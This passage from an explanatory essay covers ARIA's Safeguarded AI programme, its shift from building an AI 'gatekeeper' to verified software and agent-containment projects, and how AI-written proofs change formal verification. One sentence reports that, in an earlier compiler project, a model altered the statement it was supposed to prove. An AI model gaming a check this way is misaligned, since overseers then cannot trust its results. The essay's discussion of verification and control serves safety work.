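Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, as Ciliberto and colleagues do with tool calls. This is reasonable, but it wouldn't get around the claimed limit. Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof in T, so an output that can't be certified in T would have no proof to attach.

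### A British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research on Guaranteed Safe AI since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would find and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

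The plan changed in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialised machine learning. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had been meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but companies had since made high-risk models openly available anyway.

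In May 2026 Nora Ammann, the programme's director, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on tools for producing verified software and hardware until it ends in late 2027. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

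These projects follow a successful precedent. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA requires its teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they want to prevent. A separate team will then try to break each system, which should help expose false assumptions that a proof checker cannot detect.

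ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, not because the mathematics failed. But the programme gave up its most ambitious experiment before carrying it out, so the gatekeeper idea has not been tested in practice.

### What changes when proofs become cheap?

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help people write proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling the world or specifying what they want. Omohundro was more optimistic, and reported that several experts expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD. Progress since then has been fast, judging by the machine-written Lean proofs described earlier. It is less clear how well models can prove things about large, realistic programs, and Galois, a verification company, is building a benchmark called Metron to measure this.

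Faster proof-writing would save the most time on projects where proofs take up most of the work. As an invented example, suppose a verified harness takes 100 days of work, with 80 spent on the proofs and 20 on choosing and testing the assumptions. If language models reduced the proof work to zero, the project would still take 20 days, and no further improvement in proof-writing could shorten it.

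Some of that remaining work would also become easier. A team could drop each assumption in turn and ask a model to prove the theorem without it. If the model succeeded, the team would have one fewer assumption to test. Models could also prove some of what people now assume, such as properties of the library that connects a harness to its cache. But every chain of proofs starts from assumptions, and the team can't prove whether a cosmic ray will strike a memory chip or whether a reviewer reads what she approves.

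Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI for specifications as well, for instance to find cases in which two candidates differ. Suppose a company is deciding whether to bar its agent from sending any email to unapproved addresses, or only from sending customer data to them. A model could produce the example of a lunch invitation to an unapproved address, which would break only the first rule. That would be useful, but somebody at the company would still have to decide whether the agent should be allowed to send the invitation.

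Dalrymple hopes that training models on a proof checker's verdicts will be harder to exploit than training them on tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is right as long as the model cannot also change the statement being proved, as one did in the earlier compiler project. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme aims to help people review them.

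Dickson also objected that people who receive a proof need to know it is about the system they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet could check a proof about it in seconds, but could not know whether the company's server was running the program in the proof. Ammann lists this as an open problem. She says several techniques might help, but adapting them will take further work. One is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects a program while it runs and can attest to which program it is.
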